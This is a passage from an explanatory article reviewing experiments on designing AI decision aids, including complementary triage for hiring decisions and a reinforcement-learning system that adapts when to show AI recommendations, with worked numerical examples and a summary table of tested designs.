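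The triage algorithm advises only when it can improve on a sensible decision based on the role: hiring engineers and salespeople and rejecting everyone else. It recommends hiring only if at least half of the type's communications applicants are good, since the participant would otherwise reject them. It advises against hiring only if at least half of the type's engineers and salespeople are bad. Types B and C meet neither condition, so the participant decides alone. Complementary triage works the same way but again ignores engineers.

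Participants with the predictive algorithm did about as well as the algorithm would have alone. The other three groups did better than both the algorithm and the unaided participants. The most successful algorithm gave advice on every applicant, although its lead over complementary triage could be due to chance. Aiming the constant advice at the participants' weaknesses raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while withholding some of the advice instead raised it by only 2.6.

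Participants' accuracy of 80.1% was still far below the 96% that a perfect reasoner with complementary triage would have achieved by judging 24 of the 25 applicants correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people decided somewhat randomly when they had no advice, and that the more complicated algorithm was harder to use.

The experiment also gave participants unusually good information about the aid. The researchers screened out the roughly 35% of people who started but failed a question about how role and personality determined quality. The rest saw the algorithm's full rule next to each recommendation, with a reminder that it did not take the role into account. Even so, 376 of the 961 people with an algorithm got at least one question about it wrong. The advantages of the new designs were clearer among those who answered everything correctly, and the results for the others were mostly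 too noisy to show any advantage. Attentive people may simply be better at both the questions and the task, but a user who doesn't know where an algorithm's advice is weak can't tell when to overrule it.

### Learning from past mistakes

Real employers have no chart showing which applicants are good. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose building recommendations from records of the mistakes people make without an algorithm's help. If managers reject a certain kind of applicant and are usually wrong to do so, the algorithm should recommend hiring those applicants. It should make no recommendation about applicants whom managers mostly judge correctly.

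How many mistakes justify a recommendation depends on how well people can tell when to take it. Let a be the cost of missing a good applicant, b the cost of hiring a bad one, and κ (kappa) how many times likelier people are to accept advice when their own decision is wrong than when it is right. The algorithm should recommend hiring if the share of rejected applicants who would have been good is at least

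b / (κa + b).

If costs are equal and people can't tell good advice from bad, κ is 1 and the threshold is one-half. If people are twice as likely to accept advice when they need it as when they don't, the threshold falls to one-third. Suppose managers reject 100 applicants, 34 of them wrongly, and advice to hire changes 40% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. The advice corrects 13.6 mistakes and causes 13.2, so it is just worth giving.

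McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this kind of rule gives the best guaranteed result under their assumptions, one of which is that people's remaining decisions get no worse when the aid is present. For users like the nurses, who followed wrong predictions on cases they would have judged correctly alone, κ could be below 1, and the aid should give recommendations less often. With κ at one-half and equal costs, the threshold rises to two-thirds. The designer also needs to know how the rejected applicants would have performed, which few employers find out. The researchers have not yet run a test in which real managers use an algorithm built from incomplete hiring records.

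### Choosing the kind of help for each decision

McLaughlin and Spiess gave everyone in a group the same rule. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that adapted its help to the person and the question. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as pilates and tai chi for someone who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

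It chose based on five facts: the user's score at the start, their record on similar questions, how much they enjoy effortful thinking (which psychologists call need for cognition), the kind of question, and whether the AI's recommendation was right. These combine into 64 possible situations. To learn what worked in each, the researchers collected answers from 142 people who received the different kinds of help largely at random.

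The system then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action is best in each situation. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the value of giving help a in situation s, and updates it after each recorded answer:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, α is the size of the adjustment, and γ is the weight given to the best estimated value in the next situation, s′. To maximize immediate accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0 and r to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then moves each estimate toward the share of answers that people got right with that kind of help in that situation, and the system picks the kind with the highest estimate. The researchers had only about 3,400 answers for 256 combinations of situation and help, or roughly 13 for each.

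The resulting system mostly showed the recommendation when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants who used it were significantly more accurate than those who saw a recommendation and explanation every time. In the first, users who enjoyed effortful thinking were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people without the AI and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, users who enjoyed it less were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

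But the researchers gave the system information on when the AI was wrong, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. With only two options, that information also identifies the right answer, which the system could just display. In practice, designers would have to use a signal such as the AI's confidence, and much of the benefit could disappear.

In an invented example, an AI is right on 70 of 100 questions. People answer correctly 60% of the time alone, 90% after a correct recommendation and 35% after a wrong one. If the system always shows its recommendation, they get 73.5 questions right. If it withholds only the 30 wrong recommendations, they get 81. If it withholds 20 of the wrong ones and 14 correct ones, they get 74.3, hardly better than when it always shows its recommendation.

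When people had to press a button to get the AI's help, those who enjoyed effortful thinking pressed it 52% of the time and the others 21%. For the second group, offering the button was almost the same as giving no advice, so the system sometimes offered them only the button when the AI was wrong.

### Can an interface teach?

Buçinca and colleagues also built versions of the system meant to improve people's own skill, which they measured with later questions that everyone answered alone. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less learned more with this version than with the one built for accuracy. The larger second experiment found no such difference. In that experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less learned more from constant explanations without recommendations than from constant recommendations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was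 wrong, so an interface can help people learn about a task without showing them when to distrust the aid.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the answer the user would probably have given, instead of only justifying the AI's choice. Compared with ordinary explanations, they improved people's own decision-making without making their aided decisions less accurate. When people had to enter an answer first and the AI contrasted its choice with that answer, they learned more than people without AI, but not significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations.

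### Which designs have support, and for whom

| Design | Users who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate the relevant data | Nursing students and a few nurses | Did not remove the harm from misleading predictions |
| State the share of cancers the aid finds | Novices with brief training | More false alarms with the weaker aids |
| Show marks after the user has searched | People without medical training | Fewer misses and no more false alarms |
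| Show the aid's calculation | Students with 35 minutes of training | Better decisions when a recommendation was also present |
| State the suspect ship's behavior | Online participants | More trust, no reliable change in accuracy |
| Aim advice at the user's weak spots | Online participants who could see the aid's rule | More accurate than constant predictive advice |
| Withhold advice when the AI is wrong | Online participants | More accurate than constant advice, with a system that knew the right answers |

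The evidence best supports making users search before they see the aid's marks and focusing advice where users tend to make mistakes. Both improved decisions without requiring the system to detect its own errors. Showing the calculation is also promising when users have time to check it. But almost none of the participants were experienced professionals. Radiologists may make different mistakes from novices, so a designer would have to measure radiologists' unaided mistakes before deciding where to focus the advice.

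Good design can replace some user training. If an algorithm already accounts for what its users know, they don't have to work out how much weight to give it. They still need to know the task well enough to overrule the algorithm, and in the hiring experiment they also needed to know what information it lacked. The interface provided that training in one sentence next to every recommendation.

None of these experiments tested both trained and untrained people with both a good interface and a poor one, so they can't show how much training a better interface replaces. If an experiment did this and found that a course raised accuracy by eight points with the poor interface and by three with the good one, the good interface would have replaced more than half of the course's benefit. If the course added eight points with both, employers would need it as much as before.
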